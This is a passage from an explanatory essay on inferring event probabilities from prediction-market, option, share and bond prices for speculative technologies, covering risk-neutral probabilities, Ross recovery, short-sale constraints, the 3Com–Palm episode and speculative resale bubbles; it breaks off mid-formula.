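# Market-implied probabilities for speculative technologies: when prices inform and when they mislead

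## What does it mean to read a probability from a market price?

A market-implied probability is the likelihood of an event, inferred from the price of an asset whose payoff depends on it. The asset can be a bet on an election, a share in a company with one promising drug, an option or a bond. Speculative technologies, such as fusion power or AI capable of transforming the economy, may never work or may take decades. Market prices are an appealing source of probabilities for them because there are few past cases to count and the experts disagree, but the inference can easily go wrong.

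People who trust market prices point to competition among traders. Traders who see a sign that an asset will be worth more later buy it now, bidding up the price until it reflects the news, as Cochrane and Moskowitz explain in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong therefore has to explain why nobody has already profited from correcting it. In 2008, twenty-two economists, including Arrow and Forsythe, made the case for using markets this way in *The Promise of Prediction Markets*, which called the ability of groups to make predictions "a potent research tool". One founder in the industry has since gone further, calling prediction markets "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Bets on Maduro, Jesus Show Promise and Risks of Prediction Boom* (2026).

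Critics point out that a price is the amount somebody will pay, and people pay for reasons that have little to do with likelihood. An investor may buy a share out of hope that the technology works, or as a hedge that would pay off if the investor's own job disappeared. Jacobin's *Gambling on the Wisdom of Crowds Is a Bad Bet* (2026) makes this complaint about prediction markets, calling their probabilities "the result of speculation under given rules" and not evidence of any ability to foresee the future.

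### An event contract at 30 cents

A probability can be read most directly from the price of an event contract, which pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi and Polymarket are the two biggest US venues, according to the University of Michigan's *Prediction Markets as "Truth Machines"* (2026). Their users buy "Yes" or "No" on questions such as which party will win the 2028 presidential election.

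Suppose a "Yes" contract, which pays $1 if an event happens, trades at 30 cents. A buyer who puts the chance of the event at *p* expects to receive *p* dollars on average, so "Yes" looks cheap to anyone whose *p* is above 0.30, and "No" at 70 cents looks cheap to anyone whose *p* is below it. Their trades push the price in opposite directions until the pressures balance. Reading the price as "30%" treats that balance as one person's belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, use this shorthand but warn that a market's expectation can differ from that of its typical participant. They add that the price equals the probability only if investors are indifferent to risk, which they think is a reasonable assumption for small bets on events that have little to do with the bettors' future wealth. In general, the price gives a risk-neutral probability, which is the probability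 that would explain the price if investors were indifferent to risk.

One of their examples is a contract that the exchange Tradesports listed in the summer of 2003 on whether Admiral John Poindexter, a Pentagon research official, would be out of his post by the end of August. Early trading put the chance at about 40%. On July 31, within minutes of the first reports that insiders expected a resignation, the price jumped to around 80. It then fell back toward 50 during August, although nobody had denied the reports. The insiders had given no date, but the contract had a deadline, so even in about the simplest case there is, the price depended on both whether Poindexter would leave and when. It closed at 96 on the day he announced that he would leave on August 29.

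### Options, shares and bonds

Reading a probability from option prices takes an extra step. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, so it pays more the higher the asset ends up, whereas an event contract pays a flat dollar. But a trader can approximate an event contract with two options. Buying a call on a stock index at 1,200 and selling one at 1,201 pays nothing if the index ends below 1,200 and one dollar if it ends above 1,201. Apart from interest, the cost of the pair in dollars is the risk-neutral probability that the index finishes above about 1,200. A full set of such pairs at different prices gives the probability that the index finishes in any given range.

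Two markets can imply different probabilities for the same event on the same day. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared probabilities from option prices with the prices of event contracts on the same outcomes. On July 23, 2003, with the S&P 500 at 985, Chicago option prices implied about a 1% chance that the index would end the year below 600. On Tradesports, buyers were bidding 5% and sellers were asking 8% for the same outcome. The small arbitrage opportunity from price gaps like this one lasted most of the summer. They attribute the gap to a tendency to overprice long shots, which seems worse on small exchanges.

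Still, an index level is an event that an option can pay on directly. "The technology works" is not. An analyst who wants a probability of *that* from share options must first say what the share will be worth if the technology works, and the same difficulty runs through the share price itself. Take a company that will be worth *S* per share if its technology succeeds and *F* if it fails, with the answer arriving in *T* years. If investors discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, today's price is

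$$P=\frac{pS+(1-p)F}{(1+r)^{T}}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad p=\frac{P(1+r)^{T}-F}{S-F}.$$

Suppose the share trades at 30 dollars and would be worth 10 dollars after a failure. The table shows the probability of success that an analyst would infer from that price under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Value if it succeeds | Years | Discount rate | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 10 | 4% | 38% |
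| The answer comes later | 100 | 20 | 4% | 62% |
| The company keeps more of the profit | 200 | 10 | 4% | 18% |
| Rivals take much of the profit | 50 | 10 | 4% | 86% |
| Investors discount more heavily | 100 | 10 | 8% | 61% |

A technology company's share price thus depends on four things: whether the technology works, when it works, who earns the profit, and how investors discount that profit. To infer the first from the price, *P*, an analyst needs estimates of the other three from other sources. The question of who earns the profit is easy to overlook. A technology can succeed completely while competition passes the gains to customers. Investors who foresaw both would pay little for the shares, so a low price need not reflect doubt about the technology. Similarly, a high price may mean only that investors expect a near-monopoly if the technology works at all.

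Bonds require different assumptions, including how much a bankrupt company would repay. Suppose a company bond that promises 100 dollars in a year sells for 97, while a perfectly safe bond with the same promise sells for 100. Ignoring any extra return investors demand for risk, they expect to lose 3 dollars on average. If the company would still pay 40 dollars in bankruptcy, the loss in default is 60 and the implied chance of default is 5%. If it would pay 70, the implied chance is 10%. Either figure is the chance that the company fails, which is only loosely related to the chance that its technology fails.

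A government bond's payments do not depend on the technology, so the inference relies on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. To infer the probability of a technological upheaval from a bond yield, an analyst needs an estimate of expected inflation, a theory of how people save, and some reason to think that bond traders have considered the upheaval.

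### Why a price might contain knowledge

The idea that prices combine scattered knowledge owes much to Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central planning and used tin as an example. If a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, the price rises and users everywhere economise on tin, most of them without knowing what happened. The price conveys the relevant facts in a single number to everyone who has to act on them, even though nobody surveys the whole market.

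Hayek thought it "very significant" that tin users need not know *which* cause had made tin scarce. This saves them effort, but it is an obstacle for a forecaster trying to recover that cause, because it cannot be read from the price. Hayek was also thinking of "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or which ship is half empty. He conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best available scientific knowledge, though choosing them is a problem of its own. Whether a reactor design will work looks more like a scientific question, while whether anyone will make money from it is closer to the kind of question Hayek had in mind.

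*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) turned the general idea into a hypothesis about financial markets, known as the efficient market hypothesis. It called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and grouped tests of efficiency by the type of information: past prices, public announcements, or facts that only insiders hold. In an efficient market, nobody can earn excess profit by trading on known facts. But Fama recognized that this definition can't be tested without a model of how investors set prices. Efficiency alone does not make a price equal to an average of possible payoffs, so reading a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability assumes such a model.

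*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) then showed that a market cannot be fully efficient when information costs money. In the paper's model, the return on a risky asset has two parts. Traders can learn one part, θ, by paying a cost *c*, but nobody can learn the other in advance. Traders who do not pay try to infer θ from the price, but random changes in the asset's supply make the inference imprecise. As more traders pay, the price tracks θ more closely and those who do not pay do nearly as well, until paying no longer leaves anyone better off. Without the random supply changes, the price would reveal θ completely, so nobody would pay to learn it. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information about θ and paying would become worthwhile again, so the market would have no equilibrium.

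So prices can reveal costly information only in part, and the model specifies how large a part. As long as some traders pay and others do not,

$$1-\rho^{2}=\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n},$$

where ρ² measures how closely the price tracks θ (1 is perfectly), *a* is the traders' aversion to risk, and *n* is the ratio of learnable to unlearnable uncertainty. Put *ac* at 0.05. If half the uncertainty is learnable (*n* = 1), ρ² is about 0.89. If a sixth is (*n* = 0.2), it drops to 0.47. At *n* = 0.1 the right-hand side exceeds one, which means that nobody buys the information and the price holds none of it. These figures belong to one tractable example, and Grossman and Stiglitz say that they could not prove their conjectures in general. The direction is still worrying for distant technologies, where study is expensive and much of the uncertainty is beyond anybody's reach.

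Fama (1991), in a sequel to *Efficient Capital Markets*, called the extreme version of the efficient markets hypothesis "surely false" and preferred a weaker one, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earns.

### Hard to beat is not the same as correct

That weaker version is a claim about profits, which is separate from whether prices are right. Richard Thaler, a behavioural economist, raised this distinction with Fama in a discussion that Chicago Booth Review filmed. They agree almost entirely that investors should behave as if they cannot beat the market, but disagree about whether prices are correct. Thaler's favourite example is a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which held no Cuban assets and for years sold for 10 to 15% less than its holdings were worth. When President Obama announced warmer relations with Cuba, the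 price rose to 70% above the value of the holdings, which had not changed. Fama called this an anecdote and asked for a systematic way to identify bubbles in advance. In another debate, which Knowledge at Wharton reported, Thaler cited the economist Robert Shiller, who called inferring that prices are correct because they are unpredictable "one of the most remarkable errors in the history of economic thought."

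To see the logic behind Shiller's remark, imagine a share priced 50% above its true value, with 1% of the remaining gap closing each month. A trader who knew this could expect to gain about 0.5% of the share's true value in the first month by betting against it, far less than the share's ordinary price swings. The price therefore looks random from month to month, even though it stays badly wrong for years. Fama accepted in his 1991 review that short-run tests miss such errors. Tests over three to five years at first seemed to find them in US data for 1926–1985, but the evidence disappeared when Fama and Kenneth French excluded the years before 1941. Even a clear finding would have been ambiguous, because the same pattern appears when investors rationally demand higher returns at some times than at others.

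A price can be hard to beat and still be far from true value. Black (1986), in *Noise*, defined an efficient market as one where price is between half of value and twice value, and guessed that almost all markets are efficient at least 90% of the time. He reasoned that informed traders keep their bets small because they can never be sure that what they know is news and not noise. Economists now call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues, in *Black was right*, later found support for the guess in the way markets trend for months and revert over several years. Even if an error of a factor of two is tolerable in a share price, it can ruin a probability estimate based on that price. In the starting case of the table, a share priced at 30 dollars with a true value anywhere from 15 to 60 dollars is consistent with a chance of success anywhere from 14% to 88%.

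Probabilities are usually considered correct if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often events happen. In a calibrated market, about 20% of the events priced at 20% happen. Thaler's racetrack figures show poor calibration. Bets on horses at 100 to 1 break even if those horses win about one race in a hundred, but they win about one in 400. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

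A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong unless the probability was zero or one. Events given a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so one of them happening does not refute the forecast, although it does favour a forecast of 50% over one of 10% by five to one. Showing that a market is miscalibrated requires many independent cases. If events priced at 30% happen 20% of the time, an observer needs roughly 80 of them to distinguish the gap from chance, and about 300 if events priced at 5% happen 2.5% of the time. Contracts on successive deadlines for a single technology are not independent cases, because one delay can make the technology miss all the deadlines.

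## How can a price differ from the probability when no investor is mistaken?

Homeowners who know the exact chance of a fire may still buy insurance that they expect to pay out less than it costs, because money is worth more to them if their house burns down. Investors likewise pay more for assets that pay off when money is worth more to them, so market prices can fail a calibration test even if every trader knows the true odds.

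Consider an investor who is deciding whether to buy one more event contract at a price *P*. The purchase takes *P* dollars out of today's spending and returns one dollar if the event happens. How much that dollar is worth depends on how rich or poor the investor will be by then. Economists write *M* for the worth of an extra dollar in a given future, measured against an extra dollar today, and call it the stochastic discount factor ("stochastic" because it differs from one possible future to the next). The investor keeps buying as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost and stops when the two are equal:

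$$P=E[M\times \text{payoff}]$$

Here *E* is an average over all possible futures, weighted by their actual probabilities. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) starts from the same rule, which holds for any asset as long as nobody can make a free profit from price gaps.

For an event with probability *p*, let *k* be the worth of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its worth if the event does not happen. Ignoring interest, the rule gives the contract's price, which is also the risk-neutral probability *q*:

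$$q=\frac{pk}{pk+(1-p)}$$

If a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens, *k* is 1 and *q* equals *p*. Suppose instead that a boom has a 30% chance of happening and would make people so much richer that a dollar is worth half as much to them. The boom gets a weight of 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and no boom gets 0.70, so the contract trades at 0.15/0.85, or 17.6 cents. A disaster with a 5% chance, in which a dollar is worth three times as much, also gets a weight of 0.15, but no disaster gets 0.95, so its contract trades at 0.15/1.10, or 13.6 cents. The boom is six times as likely as the disaster, but its contract costs only 4 cents more.

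Buyers of the boom contract earn 70% on average, while buyers of the disaster contract lose 63%. Traders who know this still can't make an easy profit, because although selling the disaster contract earns 8.6 cents on average, the seller must pay a dollar if the disaster happens, which is when money is scarcest.

An analyst who sees only the price has to work backwards to the probability, and the result depends heavily on *k*. The table shows the results for a contract that trades at 20 cents.

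| Worth of a dollar if the event happens, relative to otherwise | Actual probability |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 50% |
| Half | 33% |
| The same | 20% |
| Double | 11% |
| Three times | 8% |

To choose *k*, the analyst needs to know how much richer or poorer the event would make people, and how fast the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. The usual textbook formula raises the ratio of spending in the two cases to the power −γ, where γ measures aversion to risk. A dollar is worth half as much to people once they are 41% richer if γ is 2, but only 7% richer if γ is 10. Economists have not agreed on a value for γ. *The Recovery Theorem* (Ross, 2015) reports estimates from two or three to 500, depending on the model and the data.

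Prices need almost no correction for most events. Admiral Poindexter's resignation left nearly everybody as rich as before, so *k* was close to 1 for that contract. It is also close to 1 for a single drug trial, because the result barely changes the wealth of an investor with shares in hundreds of companies. But investors cannot diversify away the effect of an event that makes the whole economy richer or poorer. The correction therefore matters little for a contract on whether one start-up's reactor will work, and a great deal for one on whether cheap fusion will transform the economy.

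### A whole distribution from option prices

A call option lets its holder buy at a fixed price, called the strike. A trader can combine two calls with neighbouring strikes to approximate a contract that pays if an index finishes above a certain level. With calls at three strikes, the trader can bet on the index finishing at one particular level. Suppose an index stands at 100, interest is zero, and the index can finish the year only at 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120. The table gives invented call prices and the probabilities they imply.

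| Strike or final level | Price of a call | Risk-neutral probability of finishing there |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30.0 | 0% |
| 80 | 20.0 | 15% |
| 90 | 11.5 | 15% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 35% |
| 110 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 120 | 0.0 | 10% |

To bet on a finish at 100, a trader buys a call at 90, sells two at 100 and buys one at 110. This package pays 10 dollars if the index finishes at 100 and nothing at any of the other levels. It costs 11.5 − 9 + 1 = 3.5 dollars, so a dollar payable only at 100 costs 35 cents. The other rows come from the same calculation, one level at a time. When strikes lie very close together, the calculation becomes a second derivative: the risk-neutral density at a level *K* is the curvature of the call price *C* at that strike, adjusted for interest over the time *T*,

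$$q(K)=e^{rT}\,\frac{\partial^{2}C}{\partial K^{2}}.$$

Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger published this result in 1978. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and analysts can apply it to options on a single company, such as Nvidia, as well as to an index. However, it requires options at many strike prices. With only two strikes, an analyst gets a bound, as in an example from *Implied Distributions*, a textbook chapter. Shares in the grocery chain Kroger trade at $24, and one-year calls cost $1.00 at a strike of $24 and $0.60 at a strike of $25. Buying the $24 call and selling the $25 call costs $0.40 and never pays more than a contract that pays $1 if the share finishes above $24. The risk-neutral probability of that finish is therefore at least 40%.

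The shortage of strikes is worst for extreme outcomes. In *Stock Market Insurance Prices, BL Skew, Conditional Marginal Utilities*, Breeden (2024) used one-year S&P 500 options with strikes from 80% to 120% of the index and did not extrapolate beyond that range. Litzenberger, as chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs in the late 1990s, had seen extrapolations into the tails miss market prices badly. A technology that tripled share prices would take the index far above Breeden's highest strike.

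Even inside that range, the probabilities are still risk-neutral. In March 2020, the price of a dollar payable after a large one-year fall in the index reached 63 cents, the highest in Breeden's data. Breeden attributes most of such movements to changing aversion to risk. If he is right, investors need not have thought a large fall more likely than not, as a 63% probability would imply. He measures risk aversion by the price of a dollar payable after a large fall minus the price of a dollar payable after a large rise. This gap jumped from 1.2 cents in December 2019 to 44 cents on March 16, 2020. Over horizons of three to ten years, its correlation with later stock returns averaged 80%, as one would expect if investors demand higher returns for holding shares when they are more averse to risk. The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because data from 2005 to mid-2024 contain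 fewer than two non-overlapping ten-year periods. High returns would also have followed if investors in March 2020 had overestimated the danger.

### Ross's attempt to separate belief from risk

Option prices give only the product of probability and *M*, but Ross claimed to have found a way to separate the two using prices alone.

Suppose the economy can be in any of *n* states. There are then *n*² prices to observe, one for a dollar payable after each possible move between states, including staying in the same one. The probabilities of these moves make up *n*² − *n* unknowns, because the probabilities of all moves from a given state add up to one. If *M* can differ for every move, it adds another *n*² unknowns, and the problem has no unique solution. Ross assumed that the value of a dollar depends only on the state of the economy, apart from a constant discount δ for waiting. This reduces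 the unknowns in *M* to *n*, so the total number of unknowns equals the number of prices.

An economy with two states, normal and slump, shows how this works. In normal times, a dollar payable next year costs 81 cents if it is payable only in normal times and 18 cents if it is payable only in a slump. During a slump, the same two claims cost 22.5 and 45 cents. Let *k* again be the relative worth of a dollar in a slump. Dividing each price by the matching *M* gives a probability, and the probabilities from each starting state must add up to one:

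$$\frac{0.81}{\delta}+\frac{0.18}{\delta k}=1,\qquad \frac{0.225\,k}{\delta}+\frac{0.45}{\delta}=1.$$

The only positive solution is *k* = 2 and δ = 0.9. The actual chance of going from normal times into a slump is therefore 0.18/(0.9 × 2) = 10%, while the risk-neutral probability is 0.18/0.99, or about 18%. Ross proved that a unique positive solution exists for any finite number of states if prices allow no free profit, the economy can get from every state to every other, and his assumption about *M* holds.

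The method relies on differences in interest rates between states. In the example, a guaranteed dollar next year costs 99 cents in normal times but 67.5 cents in a slump. Ross proved that if the interest rate were the same in every state, the recovered probabilities would equal the risk-neutral ones, so the method would make no correction for risk. In practice, an analyst in normal times cannot observe slump prices and has to infer them from options with different expiry dates.

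Ross tried the method on S&P 500 options from April 27, 2011. A dollar payable after a six-month fall of more than 32% cost about 2.3 cents. The method attributed about half of that price to the extra value of a dollar in a crash and estimated the probability at 1.2%. Simulations based on returns from 1960 to 2010 gave a probability of 0.08%. If the 1.2% estimate is right, investors thought a crash was fifteen times as likely as the historical record suggested. Ross described the exercise as illustrative, and his estimated state prices implied a three-year interest rate of 7.93%, well above actual rates at the time.

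In *Misspecified Recovery*, Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014) object to the assumption about *M*. In standard models, the worth of a dollar depends only on the current state if the economy always returns to a fixed growth path. But if some slumps leave people poorer for good, *M* has a permanent component, which Ross's assumption rules out. The procedure then moves that component into the probabilities, so bad long-run outcomes look more likely than investors think they are. The same can happen without permanent shocks if investors' fears about the distant future affect how they value a dollar next year.

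Borovička and colleagues tested the procedure on a well-known model of consumption growth in which they knew the true probabilities. The recovered distribution had lower growth and higher volatility than the true one and was "remarkably similar" to the risk-neutral distribution, so the procedure removed almost none of the risk adjustment it was supposed to remove. They present this as a demonstration that the error can be large, but it doesn't establish how large the error is in real markets. The objection is central for speculative technologies, because the assumption excludes shocks such as a technology that permanently raises output.

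Jackwerth and Menner (2020), in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, then tested the method against market returns. For 380 monthly dates between 1986 and 2017, they recovered a distribution from S&P 500 options and compared it with the return that followed. Four statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the returns came from the recovered distributions. The distributions' averages and variances also failed to predict later returns and variances. Adding economically sensible constraints made the results worse. A version based on machine learning was not rejected, but partly because its probabilities were so noisy that the tests could hardly reject them. Two much simpler methods passed, one that assumed a standard formula for risk aversion and one that used the previous five years of returns. Neither helps much with a technology that has no track record, because the analyst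 must assume a value for *k* and has no series of outcomes to check it against.

### Paying for the asset itself

So far we have assumed that investors care only about the money an asset pays, but some also like or dislike owning it. An enthusiast may enjoy holding shares in a rocket company, and a pacifist may refuse shares in an arms maker at any reasonable price. *Disagreement, Tastes, and Asset Prices* (Fama and French, 2003) treats such assets as partly consumption goods, a possibility that standard pricing models rule out.

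In the starting case of the earlier share table, a price of 30 dollars implied a 38% chance of success. If holders pay 6 dollars of that for the pleasure of ownership, only 24 dollars reflects the expected payoff, and the implied chance falls to 28%. All the holders could agree that the chance is 28% and still pay 30 dollars.

Investors who don't share the enthusiasm can push the price back down by selling. But each sale makes their portfolios more lopsided, so they stop before the enthusiasm's effect on the price disappears. The remaining effect depends on how much wealth the enthusiasts control and how easily other investors can find substitutes for the share. Jost (2007), in *Disagreement, Tastes, and Asset Prices (Digest Summary)*, summarizes the theoretical result as a price effect of uncertain size.

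A taste for lottery-like payoffs probably matters more for speculative technologies, whose shares often offer a small chance of an enormous gain. *Stocks as Lotteries* (Barberis and Huang, 2008) models investors who know the true probabilities but give extra weight to unlikely, extreme outcomes. Under the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices between gambles in 1992, a 1% chance of a gain counts for about 5.5%. In the model, some investors hold a large amount of a single lottery-like share because a small holding would not give them a real chance of getting rich. They bid its price up so far that the share returns less on average than a safe asset.

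Evidence from US shares fits this prediction. In *Maxing Out* (2011), Turan Bali, Nusret Cakici and Robert Whitelaw sorted shares each month by their largest one-day gain in the previous month. The top tenth then earned over one percentage point a month less than the bottom tenth. In *Who Gambles in the Stock Market?* (2009), Alok Kumar studied who buys such shares, which he defined as low-priced, volatile and prone to occasional large gains. Individual investors favoured them more than institutions did. Demand for them rose in economic downturns, as it does for lottery tickets, and the kinds of people who spend more on state lotteries also held more of them.

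In the pricing formula, lottery demand works like a lower discount rate. If buyers of the 30-dollar share are content to earn nothing on average over ten years, its price implies a 22% chance of success, but an analyst who assumes they require 4% a year will infer 38%. Low returns on lottery-like shares could mean that buyers knowingly accept poor odds or that they overestimate their chances, and return data alone cannot show which. Kumar's link to lottery spending suggests a taste for gambling, although people who buy lottery tickets may also misjudge the odds of winning.

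Lottery demand can raise the price of an investment in a technology that would enrich everyone, because investors may pay extra for a small chance of a fortune. But they may also pay less for a fortune that would arrive when everyone else is rich, since an extra dollar would then be worth less to them. Nobody can tell from the price alone which effect is larger.

### Futures in which money is worthless

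The correction is most extreme when *k* is zero. Andrews and Farboodi discuss two cases in which *M* may equal zero. After human extinction, no investor is left to value a payment, and in a world of unlimited abundance, another dollar would add nothing to anybody's life. A contract that pays one dollar upon human extinction should then trade at zero whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two.

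Futures in which money becomes worthless also distort the prices of contracts on other events. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of them a new technology works and makes money worthless, in another 20 it works and money keeps its value, and in the remaining 60 it fails. The technology has a 40% chance of working. Leaving interest aside, a contract that pays a dollar if it works costs 20 cents, because that dollar has value in only 20 of the futures. A bond that pays a dollar in every future costs 80 cents. The contract's price is 25% of the bond's, which is the probability that the technology works given that money still has value.

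If the number of futures in which money is worthless doubles to 40, and the other two groups shrink in proportion to 15 and 45, the technology's chance of working rises to 55%. The contract falls to 15 cents and the bond to 60, but their ratio is still 25%. Andrews and Farboodi show that, in general, the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on futures in which *M* is above zero. Comparing the prices of such assets therefore cannot reveal the chance that money becomes worthless.

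The price of the bond itself did fall, however, from 80 cents to 60. A dollar today certainly has value, so investors will pay less today for a future dollar that is more likely to be useless, which raises the bond's yield. Suppose a safe, inflation-protected bond would otherwise yield 2% a year. If investors come to see a 1% chance each year that money loses all value, the yield rises to 1.02/0.99 − 1, or about 3%.

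A yield is still indirect evidence, because other changes can produce the same rise. If γ is 2, an extra half a percentage point of expected annual growth has about the same effect. Investors might also have become less patient. And since extinction and limitless abundance both reduce *M* to zero, one cannot tell from a yield which of them investors are pricing in.

Disasters that people survive lower yields instead. The disaster described earlier had a 5% chance of happening and made a dollar worth three times as much. If a dollar is worth 1 in all other futures, the average *M* is 1.10, so the disaster makes a safe bond more valuable and lowers its yield. If the disaster is extinction, a dollar is worth nothing in that future, so the average is 0.95 and the yield rises. Anyone who uses interest rates to infer whether investors expect transformative AI therefore needs a view on how bad those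 investors expect the worst outcomes to be, even to interpret the direction of a change in yields.

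## How do hope and disagreement get into asset prices, and why do they stay?

Investors don't know the true odds that a new technology will succeed. Some overestimate them, perhaps because they want the technology to work, and others underestimate them. Prices would reflect the average opinion if these errors cancelled out, but economists have found several reasons why they may not, most of which push prices up.

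### When pessimists cannot sell

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced but doesn't own it can bet against it by selling short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. In 1977, the economist Edward Miller argued that if short selling is difficult, the most optimistic investors set the price.

Suppose a share will be worth 100 dollars if a technology works and nothing if it fails. Ten investors put the chance of success at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%, for an average of 27.5%. Only two shares exist, and each investor can afford one. Without short selling, the price rises until only the two most optimistic investors want to buy, so it settles between 40 and 45 dollars. An analyst would infer a chance of success above 40%, which eight of the ten investors consider too high. If the three most pessimistic investors can each borrow a share and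 sell it, five shares need buyers, and the price falls to between 25 and 30 dollars.

Without short selling, wider disagreement raises the price even if the average opinion stays the same. If the ten estimates were only two points apart, from 18.5% to 36.5%, the average would still be 27.5%, but the price would fall to between 32.50 and 34.50 dollars. People disagree especially widely about speculative technologies.

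Miller's optimists overpay because they ignore the pessimists who cannot trade. In a model by Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia, discussed in Lamont and Thaler's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), traders allow for these missing opinions, so limits on short selling do not cause overpricing. The evidence is mixed. Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina found in 2002 that the fifth of US shares on which analysts disagreed most earned about nine percentage points a year less than the fifth on which they disagreed least, as Miller would predict. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports higher returns on shares with more disagreement, using a measure meant to separate disagreement from analysts' uncertainty.

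Hong and Sraer (2016) argue in *Speculative Betas* that when investors disagree about the whole market, the shares most sensitive to it become overpriced, because investors disagree most about what those shares will pay.

### 3Com and Palm

In March 2000, the computer-networking company 3Com sold 5% of Palm, its hand-held computer business, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its shareholders within the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. They would also keep their stake in 3Com's other business, which was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

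Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so the 1.525 Palm shares due to the owner of each 3Com share were worth about $145. But 3Com itself closed at $81.81, which implied that the rest of 3Com was worth about −$63 a share, or −$22 billion in total. Newspapers pointed this out the next day, yet the implied value stayed negative for about two months. Lamont and Thaler examined 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000 and found a clearly negative implied value in six.

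The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, but few Palm shares were available to borrow. On March 17, traders could use options to copy a short sale of Palm, but this brought in the equivalent of only $39.12 a share, while the share itself cost $55.25. The gap suggests how hard it was to short Palm directly. Lamont and Thaler conclude that Palm was overpriced and that shorting costs kept informed traders from correcting the price. They add that these costs do not explain why anyone bought Palm in the first place.

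Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, offer a rational explanation. Public owners of Palm could lend their shares to short sellers for fees of up to 60% a year, but 3Com could not lend the shares it held. In their example, a Palm share that trades at $100 and will earn $28 in fees before the spin-off is worth $72 inside 3Com. The spin-off might also have fallen through. In an earlier study they cite, prices failed to converge in 30% of 84 cases with negative implied values. Once they adjust for fees and uncertainty, the rest of 3Com always has a positive value.

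Lamont and Thaler had already answered part of this argument. However often traders lend and resell a share, someone ends up owning it without lending it out, so the holders of $2.5 billion of Palm shares were earning no lending fees. Cherkes and colleagues accept that this is a puzzle and suggest that these holders may have doubted the spin-off would happen. But such doubts do not explain why they didn't use options to replicate Palm shares for 23% less, which they could have done whether or not the spin-off happened. On either account, the $95 price was a poor guide to Palm's prospects because it included either lending fees or a premium from buyers who overlooked cheaper alternatives.

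### Buying in order to resell

In Miller's argument, at least the most optimistic investors think the share is worth its price. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that the price can exceed even what those investors think the share is worth if owners expect to resell it.

In their example, a share pays a dividend of either one dollar or nothing each year, short selling is impossible, and a dollar next year is worth 75 cents today. Two groups of investors see the same dividends but interpret them differently. After a year without a dividend, the first group puts the chance of one next year at 1/2 and the second at 1/3. After a year with a dividend, the first group puts the chance of another at 1/3 and the second at 3/4. The table shows what the share is worth to each group if it has to hold it forever, and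 the price if both groups can trade.

| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first group | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Value to the second group | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| Market price | 1.85 | 2.08 |

The second group values the share more in both situations, so one might expect it to own every share and set prices of 1.45 and 1.91. But at those prices, the first group can buy after a year without a dividend, wait for the next dividend, and sell to the second group for 1.91. That plan is worth 1.75, so the price after no dividend has to rise. The second group can then plan to sell back at the higher price, which makes the share worth 2.03 after a dividend. The two prices push each other up until they reach 1.85 and 2.08. In general, the price today is

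$$P_t=\max_a\;E_a\!\left[\frac{D_{t+1}+P_{t+1}}{1+r}\right],$$

where *D* is the dividend, *r* is the discount rate, and the maximum is over groups of investors *a*, each with its own beliefs. The price after no dividend is 27% above the highest valuation from holding the share forever. An analyst who treated it as a forecast of dividends would infer more optimism than anyone in the market has.

*Overconfidence and speculative bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) explains why such disagreements might keep arising. In its model, investors trust their own information too much, so their opinions keep diverging and each owner has a chance to sell to someone more optimistic. The model predicts that bubbles come with heavy trading and volatile prices.

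The clearest real case is Chinese put warrants, which gave holders the right to sell a company's shares at a fixed price. *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong, 2013) reports that a boom in Chinese shares between 2005 and 2007 made most of these warrants almost certain to expire worthless, yet investors traded more than three times each warrant's total supply on an average day. One warrant's price peaked above the most it could ever pay out. A taste for long shots cannot explain that price, because a buyer who held on would have lost money even in the best outcome. Buyers must have hoped to resell or misunderstood what they were buying.

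### Why informed traders hold back

Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama argued in the 1950s and 1960s that informed traders would bet against mistaken investors, push prices back towards value, and eventually take the mistaken investors' money. Palm shows that this correction can fail when short selling is difficult. It can also fail when short selling is easy, because a wrong price may move further from value before it returns.

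De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, built a model to isolate this risk. Two assets pay exactly the same certain dividend *r*. One always costs 1 dollar. The other exists in fixed supply, and a fraction μ of investors, the "noise traders", misjudge its future price by an amount ρ that changes unpredictably. Its price today is

$$P_t=1+\frac{\mu(\rho_t-\rho^*)}{1+r}+\frac{\mu\rho^*}{r}-\frac{2\gamma\mu^2\sigma^2}{r(1+r)^2},$$

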